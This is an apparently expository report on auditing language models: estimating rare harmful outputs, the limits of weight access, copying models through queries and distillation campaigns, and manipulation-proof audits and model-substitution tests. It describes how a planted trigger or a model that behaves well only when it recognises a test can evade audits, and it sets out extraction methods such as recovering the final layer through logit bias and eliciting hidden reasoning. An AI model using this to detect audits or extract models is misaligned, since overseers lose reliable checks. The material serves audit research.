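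Both methods keep the prompt fixed and study the replies. Estimating how often a random prompt leads to bad behaviour is a separate problem, which *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) formalised for language models. Wu and Hilton tested ways to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice, using models with one to four layers. They ran each model on more than four billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for plain sampling to detect such events reliably. Methods that used gradients to search for suitable inputs gave the best estimates.

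Wu and Hilton hope that such estimates could eventually expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The auditor would define a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to any input the model might receive in use, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. This would avoid the problem that ε may be zero in ordinary testing, but it requires accurate estimates of extremely small probabilities in models with far more than four layers.

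Some methods can also estimate rare behaviour without the weights. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) draw replies only from the original model and repeatedly shift their sampling budget towards unfinished replies that look more likely to end in the target behaviour. An auditor who can set the opening of a reply could use much the same method.

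Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test instead. For each question in the test, they measure the probability of a harmful reply, either from token probabilities or by asking many times. They use the ten riskiest questions to fit a straight line to how the highest risk grows with the number of questions, on a suitable logarithmic scale. They then extend the line to larger numbers of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

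Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this method assumes the test questions come from the same source as the real ones. The method also assumes that risk rises gradually from one question to the next. A chatbot with a hidden trigger may have no measurable risk on any ordinary question but fail every time on the trigger, so the line through the ten riskiest ordinary questions would underestimate the trigger's risk. This kind of forecasting suits weaknesses left by imperfect safety training better than behaviour that somebody has planted.

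### What the weights do not settle

Having the weights does not guarantee that an auditor can find a trigger. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that anyone can compute but nobody knows how to reverse. Even someone who knows exactly how the model works cannot feasibly find an input that produces a given output, though they can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the outputs as random. A chatbot that recommended a lethal dose only when the hash of the question matched a stored value would pose the same problem. An auditor who understood its weights might notice the check and work out that almost no question would pass it, but could not identify the question that does. Whoever planted the check would know that question and could use it at any time.

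Working with activations avoids the search for an input but makes the result less certain. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the probability of rare outputs by moving through the space of activations towards those that would produce them. Searching over text often finds no examples of the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero, a problem this method mostly avoids. But some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text, and the estimate depends on a fitted approximation of how activations are distributed. Parulekar and Liu call the results diagnostic evidence, not certification, and they tested the method only on the same small models as Wu and Hilton.

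They also found that the best method depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. Their own method was usually the closest when both errors counted equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates counted much more. An auditor of catastrophic risks may therefore prefer the older method, though a developer who has to respond to false alarms may not.

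Precise estimates for one prompt can also mislead. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. An auditor might find that a chatbot recommends a lethal dose once in a million replies to one question, while a patient who phrases it differently has a one in a thousand chance of getting that advice.

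Searches that optimise for bad behaviour also have the opposite weakness. Jones and colleagues warn that they can find cases too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss others because the search got stuck or looked in the wrong place. If a gradient search finds a string of gibberish that makes the chatbot recommend a lethal dose, the auditor has shown that safety training can fail, but patients are in danger only if somebody would send that string. A search that finds no bad behaviour does not show that there is none. Even for two small networks whose weights are fully known, no efficient general method can decide whether they ever give different outputs.

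Casper and colleagues describe white-box access and thorough documentation as "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit. "Necessary" is too strong for an audit that measures only one rate, because a few hundred queries are enough if they come from the right source. They say "not sufficient" partly because developers and auditors both have incentives that can conflict with the public interest. An auditor who hopes for another contract may not look very hard, whatever access the developer provides.

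## The view that access must be limited because answers help to copy a model

An auditor who holds a model's weights can run tests that no set of queries could replace, but can also retrain the model or pass it to someone else. Developers who want to limit access fear this most. They also fear that an auditor who can only send queries could collect answers that help a competitor build a similar model.

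### What developers stand to lose

A developer pays for computing power, data, staff and many failed experiments before it has a model worth copying. Someone who trains a similar model on the original's answers avoids much of that cost. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short guide from a US research organisation, rates this kind of copying as low to moderate in difficulty and high in impact, with consequences that include lost revenue and trouble attracting investment. The guide also warns that attackers can practise on a copy before attacking the original.

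Copying a model may also harm the public. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argues in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that distillation lets others copy a frontier model's capabilities without building comparable safeguards.

These concerns apply to honest auditors too. If the developer has switched off the filters, revealed the chain of thought or provided a version without safety training, an auditor's account is worth more to a thief than a customer's. Someone could steal the password, or a member of the audit team could later join a competitor. The developer can close the account, but it can't take back the answers, and stolen weights keep working for whoever has them.

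Research on copying through queries began with much simpler models. Liu and Moitra trace it to 2016, when Florian Tramèr and colleagues found efficient attacks on logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. With 10 features, it has 11 unknown numbers. Anyone who sees the probability can convert it back into the total, so each answer gives one linear equation, and 11 suitable queries reveal the whole model.

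Later researchers recovered the weights of small neural networks, but their methods do not work on language models. Carlini and colleagues explain that many of these methods depend on making very small changes to an input and observing the output, and such small changes are impossible when the input consists of tokens. Language models are also orders of magnitude larger than those networks and contain components that the methods cannot handle.

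### Recovering the final layer

Carlini and colleagues instead began at the output end, with the language model's final layer, a fixed table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. For each prompt, the earlier layers produce a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, that is much shorter than the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the hidden vector by the matching weight in the token's row and adds up the results.

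Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. The table shows its weights and its logits for three prompts, with each prompt's hidden vector in brackets.

| Token | Weights | Prompt A (1, 2) | Prompt B (3, 1) | Prompt C (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "one" | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| "two" | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| "three" | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| "four" | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
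| "ask" | −1, 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Someone who sees only the logits can work out that column C is twice column A plus column B. Every other prompt also gives a column that is some combination of A and B, because the hidden vector has only two numbers to vary. The number of columns needed to produce all the others is called the rank, and here it equals the width of the hidden vector. To find the width of a real model, a copyist collects columns until new ones are just combinations of those already collected. Rounding errors make the result slightly imprecise. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, this method gave 2,047.

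The columns also reveal most of the final layer. In every column, the logit for "three" is the sum of those for "one" and "two", the logit for "four" is twice "one" minus "two", and the logit for "ask" is "two" minus "one". These rules contain six numbers, but the table has ten weights. The method cannot determine the other four because different weights can give the same logits.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned every logit. OpenAI's interface listed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. A user could therefore raise an unlikely token's score enough to bring it into the list, then correct for the known adjustment. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models.

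| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost to find the width | Cost to recover the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. For the last three models, Carlini and colleagues only estimated the cost of recovering the full layer, to avoid putting the weights at risk. Recovering ada's final layer took fewer than 20 million queries, which shows that many queries can be cheap if each is short.

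The final layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 and a hidden width of 4,096, it has about 131 million weights, less than 2% of the total, and in LLaMA 65B it has about 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their method to earlier layers, because the steps between layers are not linear. They also see no immediate practical consequence if someone copies the final layer, although its width gives a clue to the model's total size, which developers often keep secret.

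### How providers changed their interfaces

OpenAI and Google tightened their interfaces to block this attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues proposed options such as removing the adjustable scores, replacing them with a list of banned tokens, or refusing queries that both adjust scores and ask for probabilities.

Hiding the probabilities does not prevent this attack if users can still adjust scores. A user can raise a token's score until the model picks that token, and the size of the adjustment reveals the logit. The most precise version of this method took about four queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the interface listed five probabilities. All the versions that Carlini and colleagues tested on OpenAI's models relied on adjustable scores. A developer could therefore prevent this attack while showing an auditor the 20 most likely tokens and their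 probabilities, as long as the auditor could not adjust the scores.

Other restrictions hinder auditors more. OpenAI's interface once returned the probability of each token in a text that the user supplied. With one query, an auditor could find out how likely a chatbot was to recommend a lethal dose in certain words. OpenAI removed this option in 2023. Carlini and colleagues note that it would also have reduced the number of queries their attack needed, because each query would have revealed logits at many positions in the text.

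### Learning a whole language model

A learner can provably copy an entire language model, not just one layer, if the model has a simple enough structure. Liu and Moitra consider a table with a row for every possible opening of a text and a column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that opening. They assume the table has a low rank, which means that the rows for a few openings are enough to compute all the others. This assumption holds for hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model that moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states and produces a token in each.

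The learner sends an opening and receives one random continuation. It uses many such draws to find a small set of representative openings and learn how to express others as weighted combinations of them. It can then write new text by updating the weights after each token. Small errors in the weights could grow exponentially as the text gets longer, so the learner corrects its estimate at every step. Liu and Moitra prove that the number of queries is polynomial, which means it grows no faster than a fixed power of the rank, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and the accuracy required.

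The learner has to be able to choose the openings. Researchers believe that learning these models from random texts alone would take too much computation in the worst case, because a hidden Markov model can encode a hard problem from cryptography. Auditors also ask for this ability, as one of the main ways to control sampling.

Real language models, however, do not have this structure. Suppose a chatbot begins each reply by repeating the patient's name. A thousand names lead to a thousand different continuations, and none is a combination of the others, so the rank is at least 1,000. Golowich and colleagues point out that, for a random sample of openings, a modern language model's likely continuations hardly overlap.

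The structure is closer to that of real models if the table contains logits instead of probabilities. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built such tables for five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each row was an opening, and each column was a continuation followed by one possible next token. The final layer limits the rank of a table that covers only the next token after each opening, but it does not explain a low rank in these larger tables, which describe how the model responds to further text.

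The researchers measured the rank by splitting each table into simple patterns, sorted from strongest to weakest. The strength of the i-th pattern was roughly proportional to 1/i^α. If α is above 1/2, a fixed number of patterns is enough for any given relative accuracy, however large the table, but if it is below 1/2, the number of patterns has to grow in proportion to the table. Most of the trained models had an α slightly above 1/2 (0.536 for OLMo-7B, for example), while an untrained copy of OLMo-1B had an α of 0.374.

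Models therefore seem to acquire the low rank in training, but the margin above the threshold is small. The largest tables had about 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations, while a complete table would have exponentially many of each. The values changed little between smaller and larger tables, which is a reason to expect the same pattern in the complete table, although nobody can check this directly.

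In another experiment, Golowich and colleagues used this structure to continue a text without giving the model that text during generation. They expressed each of 50 target prompts as a combination of scrambled, meaningless prompts, then combined OLMo-1B's logits for the scrambled prompts to write 15 more tokens. The results were closer to the model's real predictions than were those of a version from partway through training. The researchers first had to query the model on the target prompts to find the right combination, so the experiment doesn't show that a copyist could avoid those prompts altogether. But it suggests that a developer can't always tell from a query what the user is trying to learn.

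### What the polynomial guarantee costs

In their paper on provable learning, Golowich and colleagues turned this structure into a four-step method for copying a model with logit queries.

1. Collect a set of representative openings and record the model's logits for each of them after a small set of continuations.
2. Draw new texts from the model, and at each token try to express the text so far as a combination of the representative openings.
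3. Check whether the combination predicts the right logits for other continuations. If it doesn't, add a continuation that exposed the error and start again.
4. When every check succeeds, use the stored logits to write new text without querying the original model.

The method has to stop eventually because each failed check reveals a direction that the earlier continuations did not cover. If the rank is d, this can happen only about d times at each position in the text, ignoring logarithmic factors.

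For models whose logits closely fit a low-rank table, the guarantee requires on the order of T¹³d⁴V/ε⁴ queries, where T is the length of the text in tokens, d is the rank, V is the vocabulary size, and ε is the total variation distance allowed between the copy and the original. With texts of ten tokens, a rank of 100, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an ε of 0.1, that is about 10³⁰ queries, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion queries per second. Doubling the length of the text would multiply the number of queries by 8,192.

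So a polynomial number of queries can still be impractical. But this is an upper bound, and the method may need far fewer. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. Their copy, which used a rank of 4,000, produced readable but clumsy sentences.

The guarantee also requires a better fit than real models have. A real model's logits match a low-rank table only approximately, and the theorem for this case requires the average error to be below roughly ε⁹/(T³¹d^9.5V⁴). With the same numbers, that is about 10⁻⁷⁹. In OLMo2-1B, the error falls only as 1/d^0.1, so halving the error requires a rank about 1,000 times higher. Raising the rank makes the requirement stricter much faster than it improves the fit. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap and regard the result as a starting point.

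They also show that a learner can estimate logits it cannot see by repeatedly drawing the next token. Unlikely tokens require many draws. If logits can differ from their average by up to 10, estimating all of them to within 0.1 for a single prompt takes on the order of 5 × 10¹⁵ draws. A user who can set a high temperature needs only about 7 billion, because unlikely tokens then appear more often. Both numbers are too large to be practical for a whole model, but temperature control narrows the theoretical gap between reading text and seeing logits.

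### Imitation by well-informed rivals

Copying a model so exactly that every probability matches can take exponentially many queries, but a competitor does not need an exact copy. A useful imitation may need only good answers to the right questions, so the number of queries depends heavily on whether the competitor knows what to ask.

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* on models that classify images and sentences. They gave the copyist part of the original training data without labels, let the copyist query the original model for them, and trained a new model on the labeled data.

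| Task | Original's accuracy | Copy made with 10% of the training data | Copy made with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (sorting small images into ten classes) | 95.5% | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) | 83.6% | 77.9% | 81.9% |

For comparison, a copyist with no images from the original source used 20 million artificial ones to copy the CIFAR-10 model, though the full dataset has only 60,000 images. Artificial inputs are inefficient because hardly any resemble real ones. Shafran and colleagues estimated that the CIFAR-10 model would respond to about one random image in 10 million as it does to its training data.

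Once the copyist had enough realistic inputs, copies trained on full probabilities did about as well as copies trained only on the top label, and both did about as well as models trained on the correct labels. The copyist was in effect using the original model to label data. Commercial services would have labelled all of CIFAR-10 for about $2,000 to $2,400, so a copyist who needed 20 million queries would save money only if each query cost less than about a hundredth of a cent. Shafran and colleagues conclude that people often exaggerate the practical threat of copying.

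This conclusion is less reassuring for developers of language models. Shafran and colleagues themselves expect labels to be more expensive in fields such as medicine. Instead of a label, a chatbot's answer may be a page of advice or a working program, which would be expensive to commission from an expert. Rival AI companies are also well equipped to copy a model, because they already have large collections of realistic prompts and the computing power to train on the replies.

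### The campaigns reported in 2026

Developers say rivals are already using answers to copy their models on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives Anthropic's published breakdown.

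| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | Reasoning, including chains of thought |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, use of tools, coding |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | Coding by agents, coordinating tools |

At 1,000 tokens per exchange and $10 per million tokens, all 16 million exchanges would have cost about $160,000. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of them, but the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. A chain of thought can teach a model more than the final answer alone because it shows how to solve a problem step by step.

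OpenAI made a similar complaint in February 2026. It told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a wider accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that six named companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' AI development strategy and said that it made development much faster and cheaper.

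OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that began in early July and sought the reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. The operators got the model to reproduce this reasoning in conversation, without breaking into a database or defeating any encryption. OpenAI warns that the hidden reasoning can contain information withheld from the final answer and can help others reproduce the model's abilities.

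These accounts come from the companies that lost the data and from their government, and both have an interest in the dispute with China. The companies can count exchanges in their records, but the counts don't show how much the rival models improved. Still, the companies and the government agree that the main targets were reasoning and work by agents, and that ordinary text conversations were enough to collect them.

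Developers have responded by making reasoning harder to obtain. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that, on early evidence, its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the reduction to limits on access to Claude's reasoning. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, says OpenAI announced a similar result in November. According to OpenAI, attempts to extract hidden reasoning in internal tests succeeded 54% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies tested their own defences, and distillers may adapt.

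### What each kind of access exposes

The risk to a developer depends on what the auditor receives.

| What the auditor receives | What someone could copy with it |
|---|---|
| Text replies | Behaviour on the kinds of questions asked, by training another model |
| Chains of thought | The same behaviour, with worked reasoning to imitate |
| All logits, or a short list with adjustable scores | The hidden width and most of the information in the final layer |
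| All activations in raw form | In principle, most of the weights |
| The weights | The whole model |

In theory, token probabilities reveal more about a model than its text does, but it is unclear how much they would help someone copy it in practice. Shafran and colleagues found that probabilities made little difference in copying classifiers with at most ten possible answers. They may help more with a language model, which has perhaps 100,000 possible tokens at every step.

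Activations can reveal much more than logits. In the model with five tokens, someone who knew the hidden vectors for prompts A and B could solve for all ten weights exactly, including the four that the logits leave undetermined. Much of a language model consists of similar steps that multiply a list of numbers by a fixed table of weights. An auditor who can read the numbers going into and coming out of such a step needs about 4,096 different examples to solve for a table with 4,096 inputs, apart from rounding errors. Every token in a prompt supplies an example, so a few pages of text might be enough.

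Gradients can also reveal a model's weights. Carlini and colleagues cite 2019 work by Smitha Milli and colleagues, who used gradients to recover a nearly identical copy of a two-layer network. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers is therefore only a partial defence if the auditor can download unlimited raw activations or gradients. An interface that runs the auditor's probe and returns only the probe's output would expose far less information about the weights.

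### What ordinary customers can already do

Refusing an auditor the same text access as a customer would do almost nothing to prevent copying, because developers already sell text replies to the public. Anyone with an account can collect them, and the people behind the 2026 campaigns did so without an auditor's help. The accounts that Anthropic identified averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, about the number an auditor needs to estimate one rate to within five percentage points. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says that developers may find direct campaigns fairly simple to stop but have more trouble with rivals who buy conversations from third parties.

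Auditors are also easier to monitor than customers. The developer knows who they are, can bind them by contract, and has few of them to watch. If an auditor's account suddenly sent millions of coding problems, the developer would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

Access that customers do not have is more sensitive. Developers have worked in 2026 to make reasoning harder to extract, and an auditor who can read it in full has what the copyists were looking for. A version of the model without safety training is even more sensitive. It could be useful to a rival and to someone who wants dangerous advice, and even a rough imitation of it might lack the original model's safeguards.

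But developers also control how much auditors can learn about them. A company that hides its chatbot's reasoning to stop rivals from copying the chatbot also prevents an auditor from checking whether the reasoning included the fact that a dose was lethal. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the company refused access to protect its investment or to avoid an embarrassing result. The danger of copying is a good reason to limit raw activations, bulk access to reasoning and copies of the weights, but a poor reason to refuse a few hundred ordinary queries or the probabilities of a short list of tokens.

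## Can an audit hold if the developer changes the model or its answers?

If the developer is honest and the model never changes, a few hundred random queries are enough to measure, for example, how often a chatbot refuses to answer patients. But the developer may install a different model a week later, or show the auditor one model and the public another. Supporters of ordinary queries have to assume that neither happens, or find a way to check. To protect against such changes with queries alone, the auditor may have to try most of the possible inputs.

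### Twenty-four queries or five thousand

Yan and Zhang illustrate the problem with an example that can be applied to lending. Suppose an auditor compares how often a lender's model accepts people from two groups. The auditor already knows that the model rejects everyone in the first group, so the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is the share of the second group that it accepts. The second group has 10,000 people, and the model might accept any combination of them.

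If the auditor tolerates an error of 1/4, 24 random queries are enough for 90% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. This guarantee holds only if the lender fixes the model before the auditor draws the names. After the audit, the lender knows which 24 people the auditor asked about and can change the decisions on the other 9,976. The lender has to keep the 24 old answers, because the auditor could repeat those queries and notice a difference.

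Even 5,000 queries are barely enough. If the model rejects all 5,000 people the auditor asks about, the lender can later accept everyone else, which moves the gap from 0 to 1/2 without changing any answer the auditor saw. An auditor who reports a gap of 1/4 will be within the tolerance whatever the lender does, but with fewer than 5,000 queries, no estimate is guaranteed to be. For a tolerance of five percentage points, the auditor would have to query 9,000 of the 10,000 people. A chatbot accepts so many different prompts that an auditor could try only a negligible share of them.

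### Planning the fewest queries

A manipulation-proof audit needs fewer queries if the developer can choose only among simple models of a known kind. For the chatbot that refuses users below some cut-off age, two queries were enough to estimate the refusal rate to within 0.1. That audit was already manipulation-proof, because the estimate is within 0.1 of the true rate for every cut-off consistent with both answers.

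Yan and Zhang turn this into a general method. The auditor keeps a list of all the models that agree with the answers so far. For each possible query, the auditor works out which answer would leave more queries to ask, then picks the query whose worse answer would leave the fewest. Once the highest and lowest values of the property among the listed models differ by at most twice the tolerance, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic method (one that makes no random choices) needs fewer queries in the worst case.

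Working out how many queries would remain is the hard part. Each input is either unasked, answered "yes" or answered "no", so an audit of 15 ages can be in up to 3¹⁵ (about 14 million) different states, and an audit of 10,000 people in about 10⁴⁷⁷¹. Planning the queries is closely related to finding the shallowest decision tree for a task, a problem known to be hard. Yan and Zhang use this to prove that, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can even estimate the required number of queries to within a factor of 0.3 ln N, where N is the number of candidate models. With a million candidates, that factor is about four. An algorithm counts as efficient here even if it examines every candidate in turn, which is already impossible for a large language model.

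Yan and Zhang also offer a more practical method that uses random choices. The auditor guesses a model and looks for a small set of queries that would settle the property if the real model answers them as guessed. If it does, the audit is over. Otherwise, the auditor learns from the mistake and guesses again, at most log₂ N times. But in each round the auditor must find the models with the largest and smallest gaps among those that fit the answers. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider this too much computation for large models, because the auditor would have to train many copies.

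Random sampling can also be manipulation-proof if the sample is large enough to estimate the gap accurately for every candidate at once. Any two models that agree on the sample then have nearly the same gap. A sample that large takes on the order of ln(N)/ε² queries, where ε is the tolerance. For the model with 7 billion parameters and a tolerance of 0.05, that is about 31 trillion queries, ignoring constants.

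### Which models are harder to audit

Godinot and colleagues prove that no choice of queries does better than a random one if the developer's model can produce any combination of answers. In that case, only the number of people the auditor queries in each group matters. If the auditor queries 10% of each group, the developer can still move the gap between the groups across a range of 1.8, out of a maximum of 2 (from −1 to 1).

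Large models may come close to this extreme, because they can memorise a set of answers and still perform well on other inputs. A developer who had seen the audit questions could train a model to answer those questions fairly and treat everyone else differently. Godinot and colleagues extend their theorem to such models, but if the auditor queries the same share of both groups, their lower bound on the remaining range is zero or negative, so it rules nothing out.

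Their experiments, which are more informative, tested 500 settings of four kinds of model on three datasets, with audits of 10% of the data. On the two larger datasets, linear models and perceptrons (simple models of a similar kind) left the developer very little room to change the gap. On two of the three datasets, decision trees and boosted trees, which add up many small trees, could let the developer change it across nearly the full range of 2.

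The most accurate settings mostly left little room for manipulation, so an honest developer would tend to pick a model that is easy to audit. A dishonest one could pick a setting that is hard to audit and usually lose less than 1% in accuracy. All the models were far smaller than a language model.

Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more than black-box access or certificates from the developer. However, examining a model's weights gives an auditor no control over which model the developer runs afterward.

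### Updates that preserve the property

Developers also have good reasons to change their models. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, call the manipulation-proof requirement too restrictive, because the auditor may have to hold so many answers fixed that the model can hardly change. In their version, the developer declares a class of models it might switch to. The auditor takes a random sample of the current model's decisions, estimates the gap between groups, and looks for models in the declared class that have the same gap. The audit is called weak if the auditor has to find only one such model and strong if the auditor has to find them all.

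The number of samples a weak audit needs depends on what Ajarra and Basu call the SP dimension. SP stands for statistical parity, which means equal rates of "yes" in both groups. Unlike the VC dimension, the SP dimension leaves out some patterns of answers that treat the groups the same way as other patterns do. For example, straight-line classifiers can produce all eight patterns on three suitable points. If one point belongs to the first group and two to the second, Ajarra and Basu's formula reduces the eight patterns to five.

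They prove that a weak audit needs on the order of SP/ε² samples, that the SP dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, and that a weak audit is possible if and only if the SP dimension is finite. Networks of a fixed size meet that condition, so the practical question is how large their SP dimension is. For rich classes, using the SP dimension instead of the VC dimension saves almost no samples. If a class can produce every pattern on 20 inputs, ten from each group, the formula keeps 1,046,548 of the 1,048,576 patterns. The SP dimension is therefore unlikely to greatly reduce the number of samples needed to audit large networks.

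Ajarra and Basu tested their method on a logistic regression that the developer replaces with a small neural network or a random forest. In their table, they report that with 1,000 samples the error in the estimated gap is about 0.023 for data on criminal defendants and 0.008 for data on students, but in the text they write that the errors are below 0.005.

### Auditing again after release

A regulator who doesn't need a guarantee in advance can repeat the audit. Each time, the auditor draws new questions, so keeping the old answers doesn't help the developer. In the lending example, another 24 random names would probably reveal that the gap had moved from 0 to 1/2.

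Correcting for the extra chances of error takes relatively few more queries per audit. Each monthly audit needs 1,235 queries for all 12 estimates of a rate in a year to be within five percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence, compared with 738 for a single audit. Daily audits would need 1,918 queries each.

The auditor's requests should look like those of ordinary customers, because a developer who recognises them can send them to the audited model and everyone else's to a different one. If the developer can't tell the requests apart, the audit measures what the public receives, even if the developer runs several models at once.

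### Tests for a substituted model

Between full audits, an auditor can use a smaller test to check whether a service still runs the same model. Researchers developed most of these tests to catch companies that resell access to other developers' models and may secretly substitute cheaper ones. The tester compares the service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model or with answers saved earlier. An auditor checking the developer itself could save answers during the full audit for later comparison.

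*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares services using only the text of ten replies to each of 25 prompts. Its test counts how often two replies to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If two services run the same model, replies from different services should match as often as replies from the same service. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4% for hidden watermarks and quantisation, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money. When the whole model was different, the test always detected it, except within the Llama family, where it did so about three times in four. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services as differing from the Llama weights Meta had released.

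In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found the same test much less reliable. For smaller models, it detected 8-bit quantisation less than 20% of the time. For larger models, its detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate, when only a fifth of the replies came from the quantised version.

Text-only tests have since become better at catching whole-model swaps. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models pick each option at different rates, which helps identify them. With five questions asked 50 times each, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for each of four models they examined closely, and it cost less than five cents. But it was distinguishing between entirely different models,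 which is easier than detecting a slightly altered version of the same model.

An auditor who can set the temperature to zero can detect much smaller changes from text. At that setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model gives only one of them. A single prompt would be a poor test, because if the two tokens are equally likely, three tries on an unchanged model will all give the same token a quarter of the time. With five prompts, this would happen on all five only about once in 1,000 times.

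An auditor who can see token probabilities doesn't need to search for ties. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" ten times, request one token each time, and average the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They tested this method on 290 altered versions of five small models, some changed by just one step of fine-tuning. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.915, while the test by Gao and colleagues scored 0.670 and cost about 1,000 times as much.

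| What the auditor sees | Requests per check | Change to detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, comparing whole replies | 250 | Quantised or watermarked version | 77.4% median power |
| Text, comparing choices from lists | 250 | Different model | Over 99.5% correct decisions |
| Text at temperature zero, using tied tokens | 15 | Small changes to the weights | AUC of 0.90 |
| Token probabilities | 10 | Small changes to the weights | AUC of 0.915 |

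The table leaves out the one-off cost of collecting reference answers. The last two tests used somewhat different sets of models, so the small difference between their results means little. Token probabilities are convenient but not essential for detecting small changes. Only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them.

A third kind of test needs token probabilities only from the trusted copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method by Zhu and colleagues that takes one reply per prompt from the suspect service and typically 100 from a copy on the auditor's computer. It checks whether the suspect replies rank among the copy's as expected if both came from the same model. The method suits models with public weights, since the auditor would need the developer's help to test a secret model.

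All these tests can raise an alarm even when the audited property has not changed. Miao and colleagues found that a hidden instruction or a different temperature could trigger one without a change to the model. An alarm is therefore a reason to repeat the audit, which should not be needed too often. The 2025 study, which used token probabilities, found 37 suspected changes on 189 services, or about 0.9 per service per year, and none on the 19 from OpenAI. The test with tied tokens found changes on eight of 53 services in 23 days. One company confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests for one model to a completely different one.

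A more serious weakness is that a one-letter prompt or a request for a random colour is easy to recognise, so a dishonest developer could answer it with the audited model. Miao and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

### Commitments to the audited weights

A developer can also make a promise, which others can check, not to change the model. For example, it can make a cryptographic commitment by publishing a hash of the weights, which does not reveal them but changes if any weight does. If the lender publishes the hash before the auditor draws the names, 24 queries are enough for as long as the lender uses that model. If the lender learns the names first, it can build a model to suit them.

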